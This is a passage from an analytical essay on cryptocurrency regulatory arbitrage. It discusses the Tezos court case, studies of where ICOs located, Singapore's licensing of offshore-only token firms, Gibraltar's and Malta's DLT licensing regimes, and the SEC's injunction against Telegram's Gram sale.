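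In August 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Tezos Securities Litigation*, refused to dismiss the claims against the Tezos foundation and the project's founders, the Breitmans. The court first considered whether it had jurisdiction over a Swiss foundation. A website that Americans could open was not enough, but the plaintiff, Anvari, also alleged that the foundation had at least one employee or agent in the United States, that the Breitmans marketed the sale from California, and that the foundation did almost no marketing in other countries. The court inferred that many of the roughly 30,000 contributors were American.

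The court did not enforce the clause choosing the courts of Zug because the foundation had neither included the terms on its English-language websites nor linked to them. The only mention of the terms that Anvari might have seen was one sentence on the tenth page of a twenty-page document. The court warned that the clause might still defeat the case if Anvari turned out to have known about it.

American securities law covers only domestic transactions, so the court also had to decide where a sale on a blockchain takes place. It relied on four facts, none of them decisive alone:

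- Anvari took part from the United States.
- The website ran on a server in Arizona, and Arthur Breitman mostly managed it from California.
- The marketing was aimed almost exclusively at Americans.
- The payment became irrevocable only after a global network of computers had validated it, and more of those computers were in the United States than in any other country.

The last of these is a weak ground because it would apply to nearly any sale for ether, including one between a Swiss issuer and a Swiss buyer, and the seller has no influence over where those computers are. The other three depend on how the seller behaved, so a foundation that hosted its site elsewhere and turned Americans away would have been in a much better position. The court's treatment of Bitcoin Suisse, a Swiss firm that exchanged money for some contributors, supports this reading. Its chief executive declared that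 it had served no American investors in the sale, Anvari could not rebut this, and the court permanently dismissed the claims against it.

The order did not decide that Tezos tokens were securities. At that stage the court had to accept Anvari's factual allegations. Unlike that court, a California state court dismissed a suit against the foundation for lack of jurisdiction, according to Davis Polk, the foundation's law firm.

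The federal case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the main question. Irrera and Stecklow (2020) reported in *Swiss Cryptocurrency Fundraiser to Pay Tezos Investors $25M to Settle Class Action* that the foundation would pay the whole $25 million, with more than $8.5 million going to the plaintiffs' lawyers. That left at most $16.5 million, about seven cents for each dollar contributed in 2017. The foundation's assets had meanwhile grown to $635 million, so the payment was a small deterrent. But the settlement covered contributors worldwide, according to Davis Polk's *First-of-its-kind settlement for Tezos in cryptocurrency securities action*, so people who had agreed to sue only in Zug had their claims settled in San Francisco.

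### Arbitrage or legal certainty

Tezos looks like jurisdictional arbitrage. Its founders lived in California, marketed to Americans and called the payments donations, a label that might have kept the sale outside American securities law. An issuer that only wanted to know which rules applied could have excluded American buyers, as some did. On the other hand, the founders could have gone to the Caribbean, where they would have kept more control and faced less scrutiny.

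*How Regulations Affect Startup Locations* (Zhou and Kim, 2021) examines whether the creators of 4,380 ICOs from 2017 to 2019 stayed in their country of origin or left, and whether the choice depended on the ICO policies of the countries concerned. This measures movement better than the data Sharma and colleagues used, which record where a project registered but not where it came from. Countries with ICO rules were more likely both to keep their own projects and to attract others. The effect was stronger for high-quality projects than for low-quality ones, some of which may have been frauds. This fits Bellavitis and colleagues' finding that the extra offerings after the 2017 bans were mainly low-rated. Zhou and Kim interpret the pattern as a sign that the creators of good projects value long-term stability.

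Investors seem to have valued a country's reputation too. Shrestha, Arslan-Ayaydin and colleagues (2020), in *Institutions, regulations and initial coin offerings*, studied 2,077 ICOs from 105 countries between 2015 and 2018. They combined six World Bank indicators, such as the rule of law and control of corruption, into one score for each country, which ranged from about −3.9 to 4.6 in their sample. An ICO from a country one point higher raised about 11 per cent more money, its token was about 8 per cent more likely to reach a secondary market, and the token's price was about 10 per cent less volatile. The link between institutions and money raised was weaker in countries with ICO rules. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that investors use a country's reputation as a mental shortcut when they have no rules to rely on.

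Self-selection could produce much of this. If good projects choose well-governed countries, as Zhou and Kim's results imply, then ICOs there will raise more money even if the country itself adds nothing. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeated their tests without American ICOs, which were 17 per cent of the sample, and then with only those countries that had hosted at least 10 or at least 30 offerings. The results held, but none of these tests rules out the possibility that good projects chose Zug over weaker jurisdictions. To do that, they needed something that pushed projects into one country or another for reasons unrelated to quality, and they found nothing suitable. Their score also has a correlation of 0.85 with income per head, so it is hard to separate the effect of strong institutions from that of wealth.

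ICOs may also have led to the rules. FINMA wrote its guidelines after the largest Swiss sales, in response to the number of issuers that had already come. Tezos, Hdac and Bancor could not have chosen Switzerland for a classification that did not yet exist, though they could have asked FINMA individually. After the guidelines appeared, Switzerland's share of the world's offerings stayed at about 6 per cent. Banks were closing accounts in the same months, which may have offset any gain from the clearer rules.

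The Swiss evidence therefore suggests that legal certainty helped serious issuers choose between host countries, but it does not show that this was why they left home. The founders of Tezos wanted a regulator that was both respectable enough to reassure buyers and lenient enough to let the sale proceed.

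## Singapore as host, and its later restrictions

Singapore attracted issuers for some of the same reasons as Switzerland. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), was well regarded abroad and took a narrow view of which tokens it had to regulate. By PwC's count, Singapore hosted more completed offerings in 2018 than any other country. By mid-2025 MAS was ordering token firms that served only foreigners to stop within a month.

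### The 2017 guide to token offerings

MAS set out its first position on 1 August 2017, a week after the SEC's report on The DAO. It said it would regulate a token sale if the tokens were products that the Securities and Futures Act already covered. The law firm Jones Day linked the timing to a recent rise in Singapore ICOs and to announcements by regulators elsewhere, including in the United States (*Announcement Clarifies Regulatory Position on Digital Token Offerings in Singapore*, 2017).

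A fuller guide followed on 14 November. As Quek (2017) explained in *Summary of MAS Guideline on Digital Token Offerings*, a token fell under securities law if it represented one of the following:

- equity in a company
- a debenture, which is a debt that the issuer owes to the holder
- a unit in a collective investment scheme, such as a fund.

An issuer of such tokens had to file a prospectus unless an exemption applied, such as the one for small offers. The guide also covered intermediaries, including the operators of platforms on which issuers launched their sales, according to Jones Day's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Release Guidelines on Digital Token Offerings* (2017). The guide explained the law but was not binding, so an issuer that relied on it had no ruling on its own token.

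MAS's test depended on the legal rights attached to a token, whereas the Howey test depends on what buyers expect to gain. Munchee's tokens gave holders no share, debt claim or fund unit, so they would probably have fallen outside Singapore's securities law. MAS was also more lenient than FINMA towards access tokens sold before the product existed. In one example from the Singapore guide, a company sells tokens to pay for building a platform where users rent out computing power. The tokens only give access to the platform, so the company needs no prospectus.

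MAS did enforce securities law where it applied. In May 2018 it warned eight exchanges not to offer trading in tokens that were securities without its approval. It also told an issuer to stop selling tokens that represented equity in a company because the issuer had no prospectus, and the issuer returned the money it had taken from investors in Singapore. Korean companies that used Singapore foundations to sell to savers in Korea had little to fear from this kind of enforcement, because it protected buyers in Singapore and most of the companies' tokens were not shares.

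### A licence that depended on the customers

The Payment Services Act, in force since January 2020, introduced the first licence for cryptocurrency businesses. In October 2022, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the minister in charge of MAS, told Parliament that the Act covered only firms that bought or sold cryptocurrency or helped others to exchange it. Blockhead's *MAS Response to Parliamentary Questions Shows Limitations of Payment Services Act* (2022) noted that many other firms in the sector did not need a licence. MAS also granted few licences. Only six token providers held one in August 2022, according to FST Media.

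The Act also did not cover firms registered or with offices in Singapore if all their customers were abroad, as the consultancy RSM explains in a review of the later rules. A company could therefore register in Singapore, run an exchange for customers in Brazil and Turkey, and never deal with MAS. Its customers might well have taken the Singapore address as a sign of supervision. If something went wrong, their own governments had to pursue a company in Singapore that MAS had never examined.

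The Act fell short of international standards from the start. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, had extended them to token businesses in 2019. MAS proposed amendments to bring the Act into line in December 2019, before it was in force, according to its *Response to Feedback Received on Proposed Amendments to the Payment Services Act* (2020). Regulating firms with only foreign customers required a separate law, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022. The law firm WongPartnership, in *Consultation Paper on Proposed Regulatory Approach, Regulations, Notices and Guidelines*, traced that part of the law to FATF's requirement that countries at least license or register such businesses.

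### Terraform Labs and Three Arrows Capital

Two failures in 2022 made the gap notorious. Terraform Labs, a Singapore company with a Korean co-founder, Do Kwon, issued a coin called TerraUSD. It was supposed to stay at one dollar because holders could swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna. In May, holders rushed to swap, and so much new Luna was issued that its price collapsed. The two coins together lost about $40 billion in value. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had long operated from Singapore, had invested heavily in Luna and owed money to several crypto lenders. A court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation in late June.

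Days later MAS reprimanded Three Arrows for managing more money than its registration allowed and for giving false information. Three Arrows had told MAS that an unrelated company in the British Virgin Islands had taken over its only fund, but the two companies shared a shareholder. This was a move on paper, like those of the ICO boom, but this time the company gave the misleading account to the regulator.

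The policy behind Singapore's 2025 restrictions predates these scandals. MAS traces its policy on offshore-only firms to a paper of 14 February 2022, three months before TerraUSD failed, and Parliament passed the Act that April. The collapses may have led MAS to apply the Act more strictly, but they had a clearer effect on rules for customers in Singapore. In October 2022 MAS proposed new protections for people who trade cryptocurrency, and it settled most of them in November 2023. MAS said it aimed to build a responsible digital-asset industry while strongly discouraging speculation, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS to strengthen regulatory measures for digital payment token services* (2023).

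The two companies are also imperfect examples of the gap. Terraform comes close, as a Singapore company that sold its coins mostly abroad without a licence from MAS. Three Arrows was a fund manager already subject to MAS's fund-management rules, which it broke. The collapses did little damage to Singapore's financial system. Tharman told Parliament in August 2022 that the country's main financial institutions had no significant exposure to the distressed firms and that the spillover had been very limited. The collapses mainly harmed Singapore's reputation, because news reports around the world described both companies as Singaporean.

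### The regime of 30 June 2025

The new rules apply to digital token service providers, the Act's name for businesses that deal in tokens or help others to do so. They cover individuals and partnerships that serve foreign customers from a place of business in Singapore, and any Singapore company that serves foreign customers, even if it operates entirely from another country. The table shows how the rules changed for firms that handle payment tokens.

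| Who the firm is | Where its customers are | Before 30 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed provider under the Payment Services Act | Singapore, or Singapore and abroad | Licence | No change |
| A Singapore company, wherever it operates | Only abroad | No licence needed | New licence, rarely granted |
| An individual or partnership working from Singapore | Only abroad | No licence needed | New licence, rarely granted |

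The third column of this table shows what attracted offshore exchanges to Singapore, and the fourth shows the change that nearly eliminated that attraction. In *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Clarifies Regulatory Regime For Digital Token Service Providers* (2025), a statement of 6 June, MAS said it had "set the bar high" and would generally not issue a licence. It explained that money-laundering risks are higher when a firm serves only foreigners, and that it cannot effectively supervise a firm whose substantive business is elsewhere.

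The second reason holds even though a licence gives a regulator power to inspect, because an inspector in Singapore would find a registration, perhaps a small office, and little evidence about customers and transactions in other countries. MAS would have been vouching for a business whose activities it could not observe. An applicant also has to give a valid reason for not serving people in Singapore, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and it is hard to think of many that would reassure a regulator.

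The formal entry requirements are modest by comparison. RSM lists S$250,000 in base capital, an application fee of S$1,500, an annual fee of S$10,000, a legal opinion, an outside audit of the firm's technology and a compliance officer at management level. A serious exchange could meet all of these requirements, but MAS restricts entry through its discretion to refuse applicants.

MAS's 2025 rules exclude services for tokens that are used only for access or for voting on a project's decisions. The exclusion matters because most issuers in the 2017 boom presented their tokens as utility tokens. A Singapore foundation that sold a pure access token to foreigners would still need no licence. MAS closed the gap for exchanges and brokers but left much of it open for issuers.

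### One month or three years

MAS published its final rules on 30 May 2025 and gave firms no transition period, so those without a licence had 31 days to stop. Goh (2025), in *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised*, described firms rushing to move their operations and staff before the deadline. MAS replied that the rules should not have surprised them, since it had stated the same position in February 2022 and October 2024. It had also contacted the firms it knew about to discuss an orderly wind-down.

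Both accounts are fair, because a firm that read the 2022 paper knew a licence requirement was coming but could not be sure of the date or final terms until the end of May. Some firms may have hoped that MAS would soften the rules after consulting the industry, as regulators often do.

MAS said it knew of only a "very small number" of affected providers. There may have been more, because these firms had never needed a licence and so had no reason to make themselves known to MAS. Even so, MAS would probably have noticed a large exodus.

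### Where the firms went

*Clarifications on licensing under Part 9 of Financial Services and Markets Act*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes two options for a firm that wanted to stay. It could apply for an ordinary licence under the Payment Services Act or the securities laws, which required a real connection to Singapore, such as customers there. Or it could reorganise so that it no longer carried on a regulated activity in Singapore. MAS wanted firms to have enough business in Singapore for it to supervise, but it did not object to foreign customers as such, since a licensed firm may serve them too.

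The ordinary licence was hard to get and to keep. Tokenize Xchange had served customers under a temporary exemption since the Payment Services Act began. When MAS rejected its application in July 2025, the exchange had to close and return its customers' money. Customers complained that month of delays in withdrawing funds, and MAS referred the case to the police, according to Linklaters' *MAS refers cryptocurrency platform to police*. The exchange had operated under the exemption for about five years, which is a long time to let a company hold customers' money before deciding whether it is fit to do so.

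Bsquared Technology obtained a licence in January 2025 and lost it in May 2026. MAS inspectors found weak risk management and concluded that the firm had repeatedly given them false or misleading information, beginning with its application. TechNode Global reported that Bsquared had done little business under the licence and that the firm said it held no customers' money. If that is true, MAS acted early enough that customers lost no money from the closure.

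There is less evidence on the offshore-only firms. RSM's review after one year concluded that most had restructured, relocated, closed or moved under an existing licence, but it gave no names, numbers or destinations. Press reports in June 2025 said that the exchange Bitget planned to move staff to places such as Dubai and Hong Kong, and that Bybit, another exchange, was considering the same. Some Singaporean founders instead sought a licence in a stricter market. In July 2026 Paymonade obtained one under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which lets a firm serve the whole European Economic Area (Chakraborty 2026, *Singapore-founded Paymonade secures licence to offer crypto-asset services across EEA*). This does not show that Paymonade left Singapore, or that the 2025 rules prompted it to apply.

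### Whether moving them on achieved anything

The objection to Singapore's policy is that it solved the problem only for Singapore. A customer in Brazil is no safer, and may be less safe, if the exchange holding their money moves from Singapore to a country with looser rules. Many such countries remained. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed 28 jurisdictions in 2025 and found that only 11, including Singapore, had finished their rules for crypto businesses. It warned that uneven rules create opportunities for arbitrage (FSB, 2025).

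Moving was harder, though, than it had been for an issuer in 2017, when a new legal seat was enough. A company could not escape the rules by sending its staff abroad and keeping its Singapore registration, because the law applies to Singapore companies wherever they operate. A partnership could not escape them by registering elsewhere while its partners kept working from a Singapore office. Some firms had to move people, and others presumably closed because moving was not worth the trouble. Nobody has published a count of the closures, so the size of this effect is unknown.

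MAS also had its own reasons to act. According to FF News, Singapore's money-laundering risk assessment rated token providers as a higher-risk part of its financial sector, although they handled only a small share of the world's token business. In its 2026 evaluation, FATF listed Singapore's role as a virtual-asset hub among the reasons for its high exposure to proliferation financing, meaning money for weapons of mass destruction. North Korean hackers, for example, stole $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit in 2025. A country that hosts offshore exchanges takes some of the blame for such cases, and earns little from the exchanges beyond fees, rents and a few salaries.

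Singapore could do without this business. Its financial sector grew by 4.3 per cent in 2025, and it has about 1,900 financial-technology companies with close to 10,000 employees (Chia 2026, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*). A small territory that depended on licence fees from exchanges would have found it much harder to turn them away. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, was still promoting tokens in November 2026, but as a way for established institutions to trade bonds and other conventional assets. MAS had already renamed its 2017 guide to token offerings as a guide to the "tokenisation of capital markets products".

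MAS continued to deal with the firms after they left. On 17 June 2026 it put Bybit on its Investor Alert List, which names firms that the public might wrongly believe MAS regulates. Hamzah (2026) reported in *MAS adds one of world's largest crypto exchanges to list warning investors* that Bybit is registered in the British Virgin Islands and has its headquarters in Dubai, while its co-founder Ben Zhou lives in Singapore. Bybit said it had been restricting access for users in Singapore. MAS could warn residents about Bybit, but the exchange held no MAS licence that the regulator could withdraw.

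## Licensing in Gibraltar and Malta

Switzerland and Singapore mostly explained how existing law applied to tokens, whereas Gibraltar and Malta wrote new laws to attract the industry. Gibraltar is a British territory with fewer than 40,000 people, and Malta is an EU member with about half a million, so a few dozen firms with real offices would have mattered to either economy. Both could also legislate quickly. IFC Review's *Offshore Finance Centres Are Becoming a Hotbed for ICO Projects* quotes a Gibraltar lawyer, Jonathan Garcia, who thought a large country would need years of consultation to achieve the same result. Kshetri (2023) agrees in *The nature and sources of international variation in formal institutions* that small tax havens can adapt their rules faster than large economies, but adds that they often lack the means to check that firms comply.

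### Gibraltar's licence for exchanges

Gibraltar acted first. From 1 January 2018, any business that used distributed ledger technology (DLT, meaning blockchains and similar shared databases) to store or transmit "value belonging to others" needed a licence from the Gibraltar Financial Services Commission (GFSC). The rule covered exchanges and firms that kept customers' coins. An issuer selling its own tokens normally needed no licence, because it was not handling other people's value.

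The Government of Gibraltar's *Financial Services (Distributed Ledger Technology Providers) Regulations 2017* (2017) contained no detailed rulebook. An applicant had to satisfy the GFSC that it would always keep to nine principles:

1. honesty and integrity
2. fair treatment of customers and clear communication with them
3. adequate financial and other resources
4. effective management, with attention to risk
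5. protection of customers' assets
6. sound corporate governance
7. secure systems
8. measures against financial crime
9. plans for an orderly and solvent closure.

Licensed firms were exempt from four older sets of financial rules, including those on advertisements and unsolicited calls. Broad principles suit a regulator that cannot predict what applicants will propose, but applicants cannot judge from them whether their controls are good enough, so firms had to find out by talking to the GFSC. *The 2018 cryptocurrency crash has not halted growth* (Spencer, 2019) reports that the earliest approvals took more than six months, twice as long as expected. Quedex, an exchange for cryptocurrency futures, waited 15 months (Government of Gibraltar, *Quedex Awarded DLT Licence by Gibraltar Financial Services Commission*, 2019).

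Firms already operating in Gibraltar had three months to apply and could keep operating until the GFSC decided on their applications. The GFSC received about 30 applications in the first quarter of 2018. By mid-April 2019 it had licensed seven firms and approved nine more in principle, while a few had withdrawn. Only 13 firms held a licence in September 2020, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Gibraltar Regulator Refreshes Jurisdiction's Distributed Ledger Technology Regulation* (2020). Either some of the nine never completed the process, or some licensed firms gave up their licences.

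### The token-sale law

Gibraltar planned a separate law for issuers. The Government of Gibraltar's *Token Regulation* (2018), published in March, acknowledged that the territory had become "an attractive jurisdiction from which to conduct unregulated ICOs". The GFSC would not examine individual sales. It would license private firms managed from Gibraltar as sponsors, and every public token sale would need one. The sponsor would be responsible for accurate disclosure, possibly in a document of no more than two pages, and would enter the sale in a public register. Selling without a sponsor would be an offence. A Gibraltar company would also have been liable for sales by its foreign subsidiaries, so it could not have avoided the law by selling through an entity abroad, as Korean companies did after Korea's ban.

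The plan would have spared a small regulator from reading every white paper, but the sponsors would have been checking their own clients.

Gibraltar's government expected to have the rules for token sales ready in May 2018 but did not publish the bill until February 2019. Spencer attributes the delay partly to the market slump, which made the law less urgent. The bill seems never to have come into force. The Gibraltar chapter of Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026), by the local law firm Hassans, describes what an issuer needs without mentioning a sponsor, and notes that Gibraltar has no formal white-paper requirement like MiCA's.

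The part of the plan that dealt with money laundering did become law. Gibraltar extended its anti-money-laundering duties to token issuers in 2018, according to Charltons Quantum's *Regulation of Cryptocurrency and Initial Coin Offerings (ICOs) in Gibraltar*, and rules requiring them to register with the GFSC followed in March 2021. An issuer needs a registered office and a local officer responsible for reporting suspected money laundering. In CMS's *Expert Guide to Crypto Regulation in Gibraltar* (2024), the law firm Hassans estimated that its own applications for this registration take six to eight weeks and succeed about 95 per cent of the time. It estimated that applications for a DLT licence, which exchanges need, could take nine months and succeed 65 to 75 per cent of the time. Gibraltar ended up regulating token issuers, which its 2018 plan was meant to control, more lightly than exchanges.

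### Malta's three acts and its token test

Malta's parliament passed three acts in June 2018. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act created an agency for blockchain technology, and the Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act provided for certification of that technology. The third, the *Virtual Financial Assets Act* (2018), covered issuers, exchanges and other crypto businesses from 1 November 2018. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) enforced it.

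The MFSA also devised the Financial Instrument Test to determine which law applied to each token. The test was an interactive spreadsheet, according to Mondaq's *The MFSA Publishes Financial Instrument Test*. The user entered the token's features, and the spreadsheet put the token in one of four classes.

| Class | What it covered | Law that applied |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic money | Digital money as existing law defined it | Law on financial institutions |
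| Financial instrument | Shares, bonds and similar claims | Investment services law |
| Virtual token | Tokens usable only to obtain goods or services on their own platform | Outside the new act |
| Virtual financial asset | Every other token | The new act |

Malta's virtual financial asset class set it apart. A token that fell outside securities law in Singapore usually belonged to this class in Malta, so its issuer still had to follow detailed rules.

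Those rules were burdensome. Before the sale, the issuer had to register a white paper through a licensed agent who had vetted it. The white paper's required contents were based on the EU's prospectus rules, and an independent auditor had to check the smart contract. According to the MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2020), the regulator had received only four white papers by December 2020. It rejected one and registered three, but one of the three issuers then moved its project to another country.

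### From 180 firms to 11

Exchanges and other service providers already in Malta could carry on for a year if they notified the MFSA, and had to follow the new rules only as far as they could. By November 2018, 180 firms had done so. Those that wanted to stay had to send a letter of intent by 31 October 2019. The MFSA's *The Nature and Art of Financial Supervision* (2023) gives the result:

- 34 firms sent a letter.
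- 89 declared that they had stopped operating.
- 57 did neither. The MFSA issued warnings about them, and the Malta Business Registry later struck them off.

Only 23 of the 34 then applied for a licence. MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* reported that about 70 per cent of firms had given up. That figure seems to compare the 57 silent firms with the 26 applicants known at the time. It leaves out the 89 firms that had formally closed. Counting those, 146 of the 180 firms, or 81 per cent, left the process at the first deadline.

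| | Gibraltar | Malta |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firms could continue if they | applied within three months | notified the regulator, for one year |
| Early interest | About 30 applications (early 2018) | 180 notifications (November 2018) |
| Licence applications | More than 30 | 32 by June 2023 |
| Licences | 7 by April 2019, 13 in September 2020 | 1 by December 2020, 15 by June 2023 |

Gibraltar and Malta each received about 30 applications and ended up with about 15 licences, despite Malta's reputation for failure. Far more firms dropped out publicly in Malta because it let them operate for a year with only a notification, while Gibraltar required an application from the start. Malta was also much slower, issuing its first licence about two years after its act came into force. Of its 15 licensed firms, three had surrendered their licences by June 2023 and one had not started business.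 The remaining 11 made up less than 0.5 per cent of the world's licensed or registered providers.

### Firms that came and firms that only announced it

Malta's leaders had promoted the country as "Blockchain Island". Binance, which lent the campaign the most prestige, set up only back-office work there and never applied for a licence, according to MaltaToday. The Korean company Coinone opened an exchange in Malta that closed in less than a year. At an event with Prime Minister Joseph Muscat, Palladium launched a plan to raise €150 million through a token sale, and it later appeared on the MFSA's list of 57 unlicensed firms. The 180 notifications are also a poor measure of how many firms came to Malta, because a notification cost little and some of these firms may never have had staff or customers there.

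There is somewhat more evidence of local business activity in Gibraltar. Spencer reports that the group that owns the Gibraltar Stock Exchange, including its token exchange, employed 70 people in the territory in 2019. Coinsilium, an investment and advisory firm, moved its core operations and its chairman there from London. But the stock exchange group's joint venture for trading digital securities had its 40 or more developers in Singapore. The best-known licence holders, such as Huobi and eToro, were international groups that used Gibraltar subsidiaries. Hassans says a licensed firm needs an office and "a handful of employees". If that means five to ten people, 13 licences would account for roughly 65 to 130 jobs.

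### What the two states gained and risked

Fee income cannot have been the main attraction of licensing. Under Gibraltar's 2017 regulations, an application cost £10,000 to £30,000 in total and a licence cost £10,000 to £30,000 a year. Thirteen firms would have paid £130,000 to £390,000 a year, too little to employ many specialist supervisors. A territory that only registers companies does better financially, because each new issuer pays registry and annual fees and needs hardly any supervision. Jobs and reputation were stronger motives for licensing. Gibraltar's stated aims included protecting its reputation, and the MFSA wanted a sector of "serious operators".

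Supervising these firms took a lot of work. The MFSA found that most applications lacked important documents. By the start of May 2020, six months after the deadline, it had only four complete applications. The MFSA and Malta's financial intelligence unit interviewed the applicants' anti-money-laundering officers, and some performed so badly that their firms had to nominate someone else. In 2020 the MFSA also inspected all nine firms that it rated as high-risk.

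Foreign banks were another obstacle. The state-owned Gibraltar International Bank accepted crypto businesses, but its British partner, the Royal Bank of Scotland, reportedly refused in 2018 to process payments for them. Gibraltar could license an exchange and hold its account at a state-owned bank, but still depended on a British bank to move the money. Coinsilium's chairman nevertheless gave better banking as one of his reasons for coming to Gibraltar, because a private bank there understood the business.

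The damage to reputation is harder to measure. FATF later put Gibraltar and Malta on its public list of jurisdictions with weak controls, though crypto businesses were only one of its concerns. Malta's failures were embarrassing mainly because its government had promised so much. Jonathan Galea, who ran one of the licensed agents, blamed the hype for the disappointment, according to WhosWho.mt's *VFA agent says biggest mistake was allowing Blockchain Island hype*.

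### A race to the bottom, or a filter

Malta's rules were stricter than the EU's in several respects, even though small states that compete by lowering their standards should have weaker ones. Its money-laundering rules went further than the EU directive of the time because they covered issuers and exchanges that traded one cryptocurrency for another. When the EU proposed MiCA in 2020, the MFSA found the proposal generally less prescriptive on governance than Malta's rules. The proposal also required issuers only to notify regulators of a white paper, while Malta required registration in advance. In 2023 Malta proposed to lower its capital requirements and drop the compulsory systems auditor to match MiCA (Mondaq's *MFSA announces consultation on changes to Chapter 3* (2023)).

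Even so, there are some signs of competitive pressure. On 10 December 2019, less than six weeks after most firms had dropped out, the MFSA relaxed parts of its rulebook that it now considered too prescriptive and said it wanted to support innovation. Gibraltar apparently dropped its law on token sales while continuing to host them, although the collapse of the market would also explain that.

The MFSA takes the opposite view, that licensing drove weak firms away, and calls its standards an effective filter. It received market feedback that the main reason firms had not applied was that they thought the rules "very stringent and too onerous". However, a firm can find rules onerous without being weak, and Binance, then one of the largest exchanges in the world, also stayed out. The year of grace also coincided with a crash. Peter Howitt, a Gibraltar lawyer, told Spencer that lower revenue had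 made it harder for firms to afford a licence. The best evidence for a filter is that a small group of Maltese applicants withdrew after the MFSA had inspected them. This evidence does not show where they or the other departing firms went, and many may have closed.

Issuers seeking the least oversight could go to the Caribbean. Christopher Simpson, a lawyer in the British Virgin Islands, told Crowdfund Insider that the territory had no specific rules for ICOs. Founders there could also have an "orphan" entity issue the tokens and hold the intellectual property while a separate company advised it, an arrangement similar to Zug's but without the Swiss foundation supervisor. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands together hosted 46 completed offerings in 2018, compared with the four white papers Malta received in just over two years. The comparison exaggerates the effect of Malta's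 rules, because 2018 was the peak of the boom and Malta's act came into force only that November.

The Caribbean attracted few issuers overall, but offshore jurisdictions were more popular for large sales. IFC Review cites a University of Luxembourg working paper that found a quarter of the 80 largest ICOs in a few low-tax jurisdictions. Such places usually have both low tax and light regulation, so this does not show which of the two attracted the issuers.

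Some founders wanted certainty as much as freedom from regulation. Lawyers in Singapore and Hong Kong could not promise Zac Cheah, founder of the payments company PundiX, that regulators would leave a token sale alone in future. He therefore set up a subsidiary in the Isle of Man solely to issue tokens and raised $40 million in a few hours, while PundiX kept its headquarters in Singapore. Gibraltar and Malta both required exchanges to have local staff, and a licence with that condition would have been of little use to him.

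## Telegram, Block.one and Binance against United States regulators

Founders who registered in the Caribbean avoided Malta's vetting and Gibraltar's licences, but were still subject to the laws of the countries where they sold. For the largest firms of the boom, that mainly meant the United States. American authorities pursued three foreign companies with American customers: Telegram and Block.one, which held the two biggest token sales of the period, and Binance, which became the world's largest crypto exchange.

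The results varied widely. Telegram abandoned its token and agreed to return $1.2 billion. Block.one paid $24 million over a sale that had raised $4.1 billion. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion and stayed in business.

### Telegram's two-round sale

*Opinion and Order* (Castel, 2020), the judge's ruling in Telegram's case, describes a messaging company with about 300 million monthly users and no revenue, which charged no fees and carried no advertising. Until 2018 its founder, Pavel Durov, paid nearly all its costs from the fortune he made with VKontakte, a Russian social network. In 2017 Telegram, which is incorporated in the British Virgin Islands, began building a blockchain, the Telegram Open Network (TON), with a token called the Gram.

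In early 2018, Telegram sold contracts to 175 investment firms and wealthy individuals rather than selling Grams directly to the public. The buyers paid in dollars or euros, and the contracts promised them Grams once the network launched.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2018) | January to February | February to March |
| Buyers | 81, of whom 34 American | 94, of whom 5 American |
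| Money raised | $850 million | $850 million |
| Part paid by Americans | $385.5 million | $39 million |
| Grams sold | About 2.25 billion | About 700 million |
| Price per Gram | $0.38 | $1.33 |
| When buyers could resell | In four equal parts, 3, 6, 12 and 18 months after launch | At launch |

Americans supplied 45 per cent of the money in Telegram's first round and less than 5 per cent in the second. The SEC had contacted the company by 2 February 2018, which may explain the fall, but the token price had also risen to three and a half times its first-round level.

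Telegram relied on Rule 506(c), an exemption that lets an issuer sell securities without registering them if every buyer is an accredited investor, such as an institution or a sufficiently wealthy person. The issuer must also take reasonable care that buyers are not acquiring the securities to resell them to the public. Under American law, such a buyer is an underwriter, and the exemption no longer applies. Each buyer warranted in its contract that it was purchasing for its own account.

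Telegram's lawyers treated the deal as two transactions. They conceded that the 2018 contracts were securities, but said that those contracts were exempt. They argued that the Grams themselves would be a commodity outside securities law, because the Grams would not exist until launch, when people could already spend them. On that theory, 58 per cent of all Grams could have passed from 175 private buyers to the general public without anyone filing a disclosure document.

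Under the contracts, Telegram had to deliver the Grams by 31 October 2019 or refund whatever money remained. On 11 October the SEC (2019) announced that it had filed an emergency action and obtained a temporary restraining order against Telegram and its subsidiary, TON Issuer.

### The injunction of March 2020

On 24 March 2020 Castel barred Telegram from delivering the Grams. He accepted that a cryptocurrency run by its own users is unlikely, in the abstract, to be a security, and the SEC did not contend that bitcoin was one. But he treated the 2018 contracts and the expected resales as one scheme, as the Supreme Court in *Howey* had considered the sale of a citrus grove together with the contract to tend it. He assessed the scheme as of early 2018, when the buyers committed their money.

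He then had to decide whether a reasonable buyer would have wanted to use Grams or to sell them at a profit. The terms of the sale pointed to profit:

- Telegram's pricing formula implied about $3.62 per Gram at launch. Reselling at that price would have earned first-round buyers 852 per cent and second-round buyers 172 per cent.
- Telegram had told buyers that a planned foundation could buy Grams if the market price fell to half that level, about $1.81. This was still more than either group had paid.
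- First-round buyers agreed to have their Grams frozen for up to 18 months, which nobody would accept for money they meant to spend.
- The 175 buyers were to receive more than half of all Grams, far more than they could plausibly use for payments.

Several buyers also testified that they had bought to make a profit. Castel wrote that their warranty that they were not buying for resale "rings hollow" given these facts.

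Under the last part of the *Howey* test, the profit had to depend on Telegram's work. Castel considered what would happen if the team left for the British Virgin Islands right after the launch and did nothing more. The Grams would still exist, but they would probably not achieve the mass use buyers were betting on, because that depended on Telegram promoting them through its messaging app.

Castel concluded that the buyers were underwriters and that the exemption did not apply. The ruling was preliminary, so the SEC had to show only a substantial likelihood of winning and a risk of future harm. Telegram appealed the same day.

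### Foreign buyers and the Morrison limit

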